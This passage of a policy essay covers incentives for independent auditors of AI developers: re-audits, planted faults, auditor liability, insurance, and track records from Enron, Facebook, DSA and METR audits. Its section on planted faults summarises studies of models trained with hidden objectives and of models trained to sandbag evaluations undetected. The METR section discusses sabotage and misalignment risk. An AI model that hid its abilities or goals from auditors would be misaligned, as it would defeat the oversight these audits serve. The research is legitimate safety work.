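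Re-audits also make it riskier to leave out a finding. In the earlier calculation, it took $6.8m in penalties and lost business to deter an omission that had a 10% chance of exposure. Suppose the inspector orders a re-audit of one audit in four, and each re-audit has a 60% chance of exposing an omission. The total chance of exposure rises to 23.5%, so about $2.9m is enough to deter the omission. With six developers, there would be one or two re-audits a year. At $3.5m each, including start-up costs and the developer's own costs, they would average about $5.3m a year. Repeating one randomly chosen part of every audit would be cheaper, and no auditor could be sure that an omission would go undetected.

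Choosing a second auditor is difficult in a small market. A rival might exaggerate faults to win the client, or overlook them because the first firm may one day re-audit the rival's work. The inspector should appoint and pay the second firm and bar it from taking over that client for several years. The inspector could also build a small team of its own or borrow specialists from a government AI institute. In either case, the law must require the developer to admit the second team, since the developer has little reason to volunteer for another search of its records.

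### Planted faults

A re-audit can't reveal problems that both auditors miss. An inspector can avoid this limitation by planting a fault and seeing whether the auditor reports it. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could use the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. The result depended on access as well as skill, so an inspector who runs such a test should give auditors the same access they have in real audits.

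Some faults may be impossible for any auditor to find with current methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a separate team could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary models. An inspector should therefore check whether other experts can find each planted fault before using it to test an auditor, so that it does not blame the auditor for missing something nobody could find.

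Planted faults can test an audit of the company itself as well as an audit of its models. An inspector might remove one safety test from a set of release records, or change a date so that the model appears to have been released before its review. The inspector would do this in a copy of the records made for the audit, because a false entry in the originals could mislead the developer's safety staff. A few people at the developer would have to know about the planted faults, but the staff who deal with the auditor should not, since they could give the auditor hints.

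The auditor would send its signed findings to the inspector before the developer received them. The inspector would then reveal the planted faults, and the auditor would remove them from the final report. To test whether the auditor reports the faults it finds, the inspector could supply a plausible but inadequate excuse for the missing test. The auditor would fail if it noted the gap in its files but accepted the excuse and left the gap out of its findings.

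A few planted faults can expose only very poor work. If an auditor had a 60% chance of reporting each fault, it would report none out of five about 1% of the time, so a score of zero would be strong evidence of poor work. But a score of three out of five would be consistent with any chance from about 15% to 95%. The inspector could narrow this range by combining results from several years, if it kept the faults equally difficult.

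Auditors may also become suspicious and report every oddity in case it is a test. This would do little harm if they investigated each one properly. The greater weakness is that a planted fault costs the developer nothing, so an auditor could report every one and still give way when the developer pressed it to drop a real finding that might delay a profitable release. The inspector therefore needs to re-audit some real release decisions too, especially those where an adverse finding would have cost the developer most.

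## Making auditors answer for failed audits

Exposing a bad audit changes an auditor's behavior only if the exposure is costly. People who relied on the audit or were injured by a danger it missed may sue. A regulator may fine the auditor or stop it from working, and other clients may leave. Lawsuits and penalties make up L in the earlier condition for leaving out a finding, and C is the profit lost when other clients leave.

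Any of these threats can fail. Most lawsuits come only after someone has suffered a loss, and the victim has to show that the auditor was at fault. A regulator can act sooner but may be reluctant to close a firm when there are only a few. Clients leave only if they expect the auditor's bad reputation to hurt them. Arthur Andersen faced all three threats while it audited Enron.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

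Andersen audited Enron from the company's creation in a 1985 merger until Enron dismissed it in January 2002. In the mid-1990s it also took over much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company normally runs on itself, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Many Andersen staff had desks in Enron's headquarters. Others went to work for Enron, including Richard Causey, who worked on the Enron audit before moving in 1991 and became chief accounting officer, and Jeffrey McMahon, who became treasurer.

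David Duncan became Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account in 1997. Today's five-year limit on lead partners would have let him stay until Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen kept its other ties to Enron when he replaced the previous partner.

Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. In 1999, one of Andersen's accounting specialists told Duncan that letting Fastow run such a partnership was a terrible idea. Duncan agreed, but accepted the arrangement on condition that Enron's board approved it. Another specialist, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions, but Duncan's team did not follow his advice. In March 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen took him off Enron work.

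On 5 February 2001, 14 Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email written the next day, they discussed Enron's aggressive accounting, its reliance on complicated deals to meet profit targets, and Fastow's conflict of interest. They also asked whether Andersen's fees, which had come to $52m in 2000 and which they thought could reach $100m a year, might look like a threat to its independence. They decided to keep Enron because they believed they had the right people and procedures to manage the risk.

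A week later, Duncan told the audit committee of Enron's board that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about these related-party deals for adequacy and would sign a clean opinion. William Powers, Raymond Troubh and Herbert Winokur (2002), who investigated for the board, compared the email with the presentation in their *Report of Investigation*. Enron had also hidden some facts from Andersen, so the auditor did not know everything that was wrong. But Andersen's partners had discussed serious worries among themselves and did not tell the committee about them.

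Enron announced large losses in October 2001. Over the next few weeks, the Houston office of its auditor, Andersen, destroyed many documents about the audit. In November, Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, wiping out nearly $600m of profit, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. In March 2002, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice over the destroyed documents. Hundreds of clients left before a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then Andersen had almost no staff left. The firm collapsed because of the obstruction charge, without any court having convicted it of doing a bad audit.

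### Whether reputation restrained Andersen

Andersen had more than 2,000 other listed clients, so it had about as much reputation to lose as any auditor could, but it still did not audit Enron honestly. One reason, described earlier, is that the partners on the account had far more to lose from Enron's departure than the firm did. Another is that Andersen had survived scandals before.

Andersen had audited Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, since before the company went public in 1971. Until 1997, all of Waste Management's finance chiefs and chief accounting officers had previously worked at Andersen. The company later admitted to overstating its profits by more than $1 billion. In June 2001, Andersen agreed to pay the SEC $7m, about seven weeks of its fees from Enron, as a penalty for false audit reports. Most of Andersen's clients stayed despite this penalty and the $110m it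 had agreed to pay a month earlier to settle a lawsuit by shareholders of another client, Sunbeam.

Researchers have tried to measure how much Andersen's disgrace cost the companies it audited. Chaney and Philipich's *Shredded Reputation* (2002) found that shares in its large clients other than Enron fell by about 2%, after adjusting for market movements, in the days around Andersen's admission that it had destroyed documents. Shares in the Houston office's clients fell further. Nelson, Price and Rountree's *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal* (2008) attributed much of the fall to other bad news in industries where Andersen had many clients, such as energy.

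The rest of Andersen's work may have been no worse than its rivals'. Eisenberg and Macey's *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) found no sign that Andersen's large clients had to correct their accounts more often than those of the other big firms. But Krishnan's *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News in a Timely Fashion?* (2005) found that Andersen's Houston clients were slower to record bad news than other firms' clients there. A firm's general reputation can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the office, or the partner, responsible for one important client.

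Reputation has worked better elsewhere. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) examines KPMG in Germany, where the law capped auditors' liability at a few million euros. KPMG's clients lost about 3% of their market value around the exposure of a fraud at ComROAD, a technology company that KPMG had audited, and more clients than usual then left KPMG. Because investors could recover little by suing the auditor, the fall in market value is good evidence that they cared about the quality of the audits.

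*Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2020) explains why investors often fail to punish auditors. They know little about how an audit was done, each has little to gain from finding out, and they struggle to act together. Auditors of AI developers are even harder to punish this way, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no investment to withdraw. Business customers might hold auditors to account instead. Miles Brundage suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that large companies buying AI models may start to demand audits. A customer that wanted assurance about its own risks would have a reason to reject a discredited auditor's reports, but less reason to care about dangers to other people.

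### What happened when the law on liability changed

Auditors' liability has changed sharply in several places, which lets researchers see whether audits changed too.

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to bring securities suits by requiring them to set out detailed evidence of fraud at the start. Before the Act, an auditor found partly responsible might have to pay the whole loss if the company was bankrupt. Afterward, an auditor generally had to pay only its own share unless it had knowingly broken the law.

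Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, found that auditors of companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have warned of the danger once the act was in force. Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, found that clients of the six largest audit firms began using accruals more aggressively to raise profits, while clients of smaller firms did not. This difference makes sense if lawsuits mainly frighten auditors with enough money to be worth suing.

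Both studies compare one period with another, but the late 1990s were unusual. Share prices were booming, and a 1994 Supreme Court decision had already stopped investors from suing auditors merely for assisting a fraud. The boom or the ruling may therefore have contributed to the weaker audits, along with Congress's actions.

Britain offers a cleaner comparison because audit firms there could choose when to limit their partners' liability. From 2001, they could become limited liability partnerships, which protected partners' homes and savings if another partner's audit led to a ruinous claim. In *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) followed firms before and after they switched. They found that firms more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to switch, but found no evidence that audit quality or fees then fell.

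By contrast, Firth, Mo and Wong's *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* (2012) found that Chinese audit firms whose partners had unlimited liability were more willing to express reservations about clients' accounts than firms with limited liability. Both results may be right. A British firm that switched to limited liability still had its own capital, insurance cover and reputation to lose, so protecting its partners' personal wealth removed only part of a large potential loss. Chinese firms had less to lose besides their partners' wealth.

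American states also differ in who may sue an auditor for carelessness. Some allow only the client and a few people the auditor knew would rely on its report, while others let a wider group of lenders and investors sue. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared struggling companies in different states and found that auditors gave more warnings where they faced greater liability. The same federal securities law applied in every state, which strengthens the result, but the states differ in other ways that might affect audits.

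The studies suggest that liability makes auditors stricter when it threatens money they have, and that its effect weakens when they already worry about other losses. AI evaluators have little capital and few other clients, so they resemble neither the big American firms nor the British ones.

### When liability is too high

An auditor that fears lawsuits can do a better audit, but it can also refuse the work. Shu's *Auditor Resignations* (2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients whose risk of attracting lawsuits had increased. The most dangerous AI developer could therefore have the fewest willing auditors. Under the Illinois act, that developer would still need an audit and could be fined up to $1m for a first failure to have one, so it would probably hire whichever auditor would accept the work.

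Very high liability might push work towards auditors with little to lose, on whom liability has almost no effect. Suppose an audit carries a 0.5% chance of a claim larger than any auditor could pay. A firm with $100m in assets should add $500,000 to its fee to cover the risk, while a firm with $2m needs to add only $10,000. The poorer firm can underbid by $490,000 without being any better at auditing.

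Liability can also make reports less useful. In *Do Going Concern Audit Reports Protect Auditors from Litigation?* (2013), Kaplan and Williams found that warning of a client's possible failure reduced an auditor's risk of a lawsuit. An AI auditor might similarly protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in a developer's safeguards. If all six developers received 40 warnings each year, a regulator could not tell which one had a serious problem, and the auditor could later point to one of its warnings and claim to have reported the problem.

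Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors, which would legally protect people who audit in good faith and follow established best practice. They say this protection should not leave a liability gap. Safe harbors would reassure careful auditors, but they depend on settled standards, which AI auditing lacks. Until those exist, a court would have to decide what best practice was, and auditors could not be sure in advance that they were protected.

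### What the 2026 laws say about liability

| Measure | Can injured people sue the auditor? | What else can the auditor lose? | Does a good audit help the developer in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Only under existing law | Nothing under the act | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No special rule in the audit clause | No penalty in the audit clause | No provision in the audit clause |
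| FRONTIER Act, six-monthly assessment | Almost never, if the loss comes from a catastrophic risk | Its licence | No provision in the assessment clause |
| Connecticut pilot | No provision | State approval | Yes, as evidence in some private lawsuits |

Illinois's frontier AI act penalizes developers but not auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk covers only developers, so an auditor that signed a false report would not break it. The act creates no new private right to sue but preserves existing ones. A victim could still sue the auditor for negligence under general law, but would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed a duty of care to someone it had never dealt with. Evidence would be hard to find before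 suing, because the act exempts the state's copies of unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests.

The FRONTIER Act goes further and would make a licensed IVO immune from suit under federal and state law if a catastrophic risk of a model it has assessed materializes. The U.S. House text allows one exception, for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. The victim also could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had acted consistently with its duties under the bill and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

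The exception does not cover property. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw, and a model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but its enforcement clause for assessments sets fines only for developers.

The main penalty an IVO would face is losing its licence. Under the bill, the government must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to apply the remedy was to blame. This gives an IVO that has found a serious problem a strong reason to report it. It also encourages IVOs to report everything defensively, though vague warnings would offer little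 protection because the IVO must also have recommended an adequate remedy.

Supporters of immunity could argue that nobody would accept the work without it, and that a small IVO could pay only a tiny part of a catastrophic loss. But immunity would also cover a large accounting firm that could pay a great deal. It would also stop most cases before the victims' lawyers could read the auditor's files, which is one way bad audits are discovered.

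### Favorable audits as a defense for the developer

Connecticut's pilot, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031, deals with the developer's liability. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer sued for personal injury or property damage may show the court that an approved IVO had verified its model. The verification must cover the specific harm in the case. For example, a developer could not answer a claim about a cyberattack with a certificate showing that an IVO had checked its model for dangerous medical advice.

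The certificate has no weight when the attorney general or a state agency takes action against the developer. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something material or ignored a correction the IVO required. The act's wording only withdraws its special rule from such a developer, but the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), in its official analysis, interprets this to mean that the court may not hear about the certificate at all.

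Even this limited protection gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient IVO. But the victim's lawyers can challenge the evidence by arguing that the IVO tested too little or believed whatever the developer told it, and they have good reason to look for proof. If they succeed and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, the state may withdraw its approval of the IVO.

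Ball (2025) proposed that developers who volunteer for private certification be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. The earlier design for California's SB 813 also offered a shield. Under a full shield, a court would dismiss the claim as soon as the developer produced its certificate, and nobody would examine whether the certificate deserved to be trusted. Connecticut's approach is safer for this reason, though it gives developers less incentive to take part.

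Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, with legal clarity and access to insurance as rewards. Legal rewards do less damage in the voluntary part, because more cases there would reach court and show whether certificates were reliable.

### Why a small evaluator cannot pay for a catastrophe

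The Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than $1 billion of property damage. AVERI, Brundage's institute, raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. AVERI does not have an auditor's potential liabilities, but its funding gives an idea of the size of organizations in this field. An auditor with that much money could cover less than 1% of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic.

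Economists call someone judgment-proof if they owe more than they can pay. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such people take too little care, because they ignore harm they will never pay for. Suppose an auditor can spend an extra $1m a year on testing, which lowers its chance of carelessly missing a flaw from 0.5% to 0.2%, and that missing the flaw would lead to a $1 billion loss. The testing reduces the public's expected loss by $3m a year, so it is well worth paying for.

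But if the auditor has $10m in assets, the testing reduces its expected loss by only 0.3% of $10m, or $30,000. Liability alone would not make the $1m worth spending unless the auditor had at least $333m to lose. Raising the damages from $1 billion to $10 billion would make no difference.

A ruined auditor can pay little compensation. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion in settlements, nearly all of it from banks. The American firm of Andersen, Enron's auditor, contributed $72.5 million.

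The same limit applies to smaller penalties. In the earlier example, an auditor with one client gained an expected $0.68m by leaving out a finding, so with a 10% chance of exposure, it took a $6.8m loss to deter it. An auditor with only $5m would still expect to gain from the omission, however large the fine. Losing $5m would be enough to deter it if the chance of exposure were at least 13.6%, and the program of re-audits described earlier would raise that chance to 23.5%. The FRONTIER Act would help with detection, because it lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

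A regulator can also hold back part of an auditor's fee so that some money is available if an audit fails. Suppose it withheld 20% of a $2.14m yearly fee and released each year's share five years later, unless an inspector had found that year's audit seriously deficient. By the fifth audit, the regulator would hold about $2.1m, a full year's fee. The sum at risk would grow as the auditor became more familiar with the developer. An auditor with little cash might struggle to pay its staff in the meantime, so the regulator would have to allow a higher fee or start by withholding a smaller share.

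Some penalties can deter auditors regardless of their wealth. A five-year ban from the profession, for example, threatens a lead auditor's career however small the firm is. It also directly affects the person whose judgement matters most, which Andersen's liability as a firm did not.

Requiring auditors to hold more capital or insurance would directly raise the limit on what they can pay, but a requirement of $100m would probably exclude every specialist evaluator and leave the work to large accounting firms. Auditors should also have to pay part of every claim themselves, because they have even less reason to be careful if an insurer pays the whole claim.

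### Replacing the verifier with an insurer

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes replacing the auditor with an insurer, which would have much more money. Developers would have to buy liability insurance covering harm their models cause. The insurer would then have its own reason to examine a developer carefully, because it would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client to a rival if it overestimated it. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an independent firm to do the assessment.

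The government would set a minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers could pay claims, which takes little knowledge of AI. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A large change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights to the public, would trigger a new review. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, which began in 1894 with support from fire insurers. The insurers needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

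The plan depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not work without liability. If a certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer's insurer would have no claims to pay and no reason to look for dangers. Compulsory insurance is therefore hard to combine with the legal protection that some supporters of IVOs want.

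Insurers can be lenient too. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss large enough to trigger its policy. An insurer that ignores the danger has about a 90% chance of going ten years without paying a claim. During that time, it can win clients from careful rivals by charging less and demanding fewer safety measures. The managers who sold the policies may have collected their bonuses and left before the first claim. Insurers are still an improvement on paid auditors because their mistakes eventually cost them money, but the loss might not come until after the tenth renewal.

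Experience with cyber insurance supports this worry. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers curb risk as well as price it. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough by itself. He thinks developers should share the cost of claims and insurers should hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

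Pricing the insurance is also difficult. CSIS argues that insurers of businesses that use AI cannot see which models those businesses run or whether the claimed controls exist. An insurer of a developer could require access as a condition of cover, but it would still have no long record of past disasters to base its estimates on. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. AI insurers would charge more where they were unsure, so a developer could lower its premium by being easier to inspect. This is plausible for common harms, but for rare ones two honest insurers could quote very different prices, and the developer would naturally choose the lower.

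The worst losses would exceed the limit of any insurance policy. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. An insurer whose policy stops at $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $500 million or $500 billion, so it gains nothing from precautions that would only make the largest disasters smaller. Weil concedes that for these risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums do not reflect.

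He also suggests ways to cover more of the loss. All developers could be required to contribute after a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as owners of American nuclear reactors are after an accident at another plant. Each would then have a reason to care about the others' safety. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, while the developer is still able to pay. Many precautions, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses, so an insurer that demands them to limit its own payouts would also help reduce losses beyond its policy limit.

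An insurer would still be an imperfect replacement for an auditor who reports to the public. If it discovered that a developer had skipped a safety test, it could raise the premium and say nothing. The regulator and the people at risk would learn of the problem only if the law required the insurer to disclose what it had found.

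## Checking a series of audits for signs of capture

Fines and insurance can discipline an auditor for becoming lenient only if somebody notices the change, and outsiders usually have little evidence except the auditor's published reports. Three series of such reports already exist for technology companies: PwC's privacy assessments of Facebook, the yearly audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and METR's reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Each series covers too few rounds to show a trend. But each includes results that an outsider might take for signs of capture, and some include enough detail to check.

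### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011, Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about how much of their information outside apps could see. The resulting 2012 order required an outside assessment of the company's privacy practices every two years, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do it. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the agency's own leaders saw potential conflicts of interest in it.

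| Report | Period covered | PwC's conclusion | What happened in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About six months to February 2013 | Privacy controls effective, with a caveat about device makers | Some device makers could retrieve data about users' friends |
| 2015 | Two years to February 2015 | Privacy controls effective | An app collected data that Cambridge Analytica obtained |
| 2017 | Two years to February 2017 | Privacy controls effective | Facebook learned what had happened to the data |

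Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app that collected it but had a friend who had. Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*, but the scale became public only in spring 2018. PwC's third favorable report therefore covered the period in which Facebook learned of the harvesting.

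The privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of that report through a freedom of information request. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) says the public version is 54 pages long and more than half of it is fully redacted. The rest does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

PwC's opinion was also narrower than it sounded, because it covered only the privacy program that Facebook's managers had described in a written assertion. If, for example, the managers had listed ten controls and none checked what app makers did with data after collecting it, PwC could have found all ten working and still missed that risk. An Illinois auditor could make the same mistake by comparing an AI developer's conduct only with the developer's own framework.

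The three reports are poor evidence that PwC became more lenient over time, because its first conclusion was as favorable as its third. In the first report, in 2013, PwC included a caveat about device makers but still judged the controls effective. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* explains that for a decade some device makers could retrieve information even from users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. Someone who counted only adverse conclusions would have recorded zero for every round and missed the caveat.

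William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap". The FTC changed the arrangement in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle accusations that it had violated the earlier order. Under the new order, the FTC must approve the assessor and can remove it. The assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, rather than primarily on managers' assertions. It reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board, and the company may not mislead the assessor.

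In May 2023, the FTC announced that the assessor's first report under the new order had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy program. This was a marked change from three favorable conclusions in a row. But the order had changed how the assessor was appointed and the methods it used, and Facebook's practices had changed too, so one report is not enough to tell which change mattered most.

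### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA audits cover many companies at once, so readers can compare auditors as well as years. For each of a platform's obligations, the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion, or declines to reach a conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG carried out some of these audits itself, so it has an interest in how they are judged.

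| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines covered | 19 | 23 |
| Share with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of platforms that failed overall hardly changed in the second round, but the share of negative opinions on single obligations almost halved. KPMG describes this as steady improvement, and it may be right, since platforms had a year to fix what the first audits had criticised. The second round also included four new platforms, among them Stripchat, a pornography site that received the only fully positive overall opinion.

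The halving could also have happened because auditors declined to conclude on obligations they would earlier have reported as breaches. The three figures for single obligations add up to 100%, so they leave out the obligations on which auditors declined to conclude. Suppose auditors judge 100 obligations and find 11 breaches. If they decline to conclude on five of those 11 the next year and change nothing else, they report six breaches among 95 obligations, or about 6%. This would produce the same drop as in KPMG's table even if no platform had improved. KPMG's figures don't show how much of the real drop came from this, but the case of X, formerly Twitter, shows that it can happen.

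X's first auditor was FTI Consulting. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising. X also told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced the document.

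The European Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. X cited the investigation as a reason not to follow FTI's recommendations, then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO followed its industry group's guidance, which tells auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion when the Commission is investigating the same matter. According to KPMG, X then received no negative opinions on individual obligations, although BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of investigations there.

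Supporters of the guidance argue that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later disagrees with them. X may have had other reasons to change firms, and EU law requires many companies to change financial auditors periodically. But X changed after one round, long before the DSA's ten-year limit, and the new firm's published guidance made its silence on the disputed points predictable. The change is the clearest sign in any of the three series that a company can escape criticism by choosing its auditor. It is little evidence about the effects of familiarity, because FTI had audited X for only a year.

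Most auditors kept their clients after giving a negative overall opinion. Of the 19 platforms and search engines in the first round, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditor for the second. Google reappointed EY for all five of its services. Since 16 of the 19 had received a negative overall opinion, at least 14 kept the auditor that gave it. Such opinions may have been too common to embarrass the companies that received them. FTI stood out because it criticised X on a point where the other auditors had been milder or had said nothing.

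The same auditor can also become much stricter. Wikipedia kept the same auditor in 2024 and 2025, but went from being the only platform with no negative opinions to having the highest share of them. KPMG's counting method may explain part of the jump. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, so one negative opinion could count several times.

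Researchers have mostly criticised how little the audits tested. Albert found that auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether the assessment was any good. The DSA requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on risks, for example. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new assessment is needed, but avoided deciding whether a particular launch had required one. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms themselves. KPMG adds that auditors were inconsistent about disclosing how they had tested each obligation.

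A favorable change in audit opinions may reflect better paperwork. KPMG found that platforms' systems for assessing risks had matured by the second round. But Arning compared the platforms' own risk reports from the same two years for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate.

The third round of audits is still being published. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI had lost X as a client after criticising it, yet it criticised Pornhub twice, and Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the first time. The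 Commission had published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, which gave auditors a firmer standard than they have for systemic risks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing to a series of AI safety audits. METR examines the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, sees non-public evidence and publishes a conclusion. It takes no fees from developers, though it depends on them for access.

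The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its May review covered the danger that AI could automate research, and two more reviews followed in the autumn.

| Review | What METR could use | What METR concluded |
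|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers, one structured interview | Risk low, but some of Anthropic's arguments may be overconfident |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other non-public evidence | Evidence generally clear |
| May 2026, automated research | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Risk very low, but the report's evidence did not establish this |
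| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's criticism has not become milder. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since suggested that the model could not automate research. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

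In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers also doubted that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company about whether its July models might already have reached the warning level.

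If familiarity had made METR lenient, one would expect its language to become milder over time, but it became harsher. The five reviews span only 13 months and cover three subjects and several models, so the harsher language could reflect more capable models or weaker reports. Every time METR judged the overall risk, it also agreed that the risk was low. Either the risk was low each time, or METR's methods could not have shown a higher one.

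METR's access has both decreased and increased. Its October 2026 review was "relatively lightweight" and relied on a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR made only small changes that left its conclusions intact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, five days before the review came out, that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR had begun the review before then, under the old terms.

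As METR gained more access, it also saw more evidence that it could not publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

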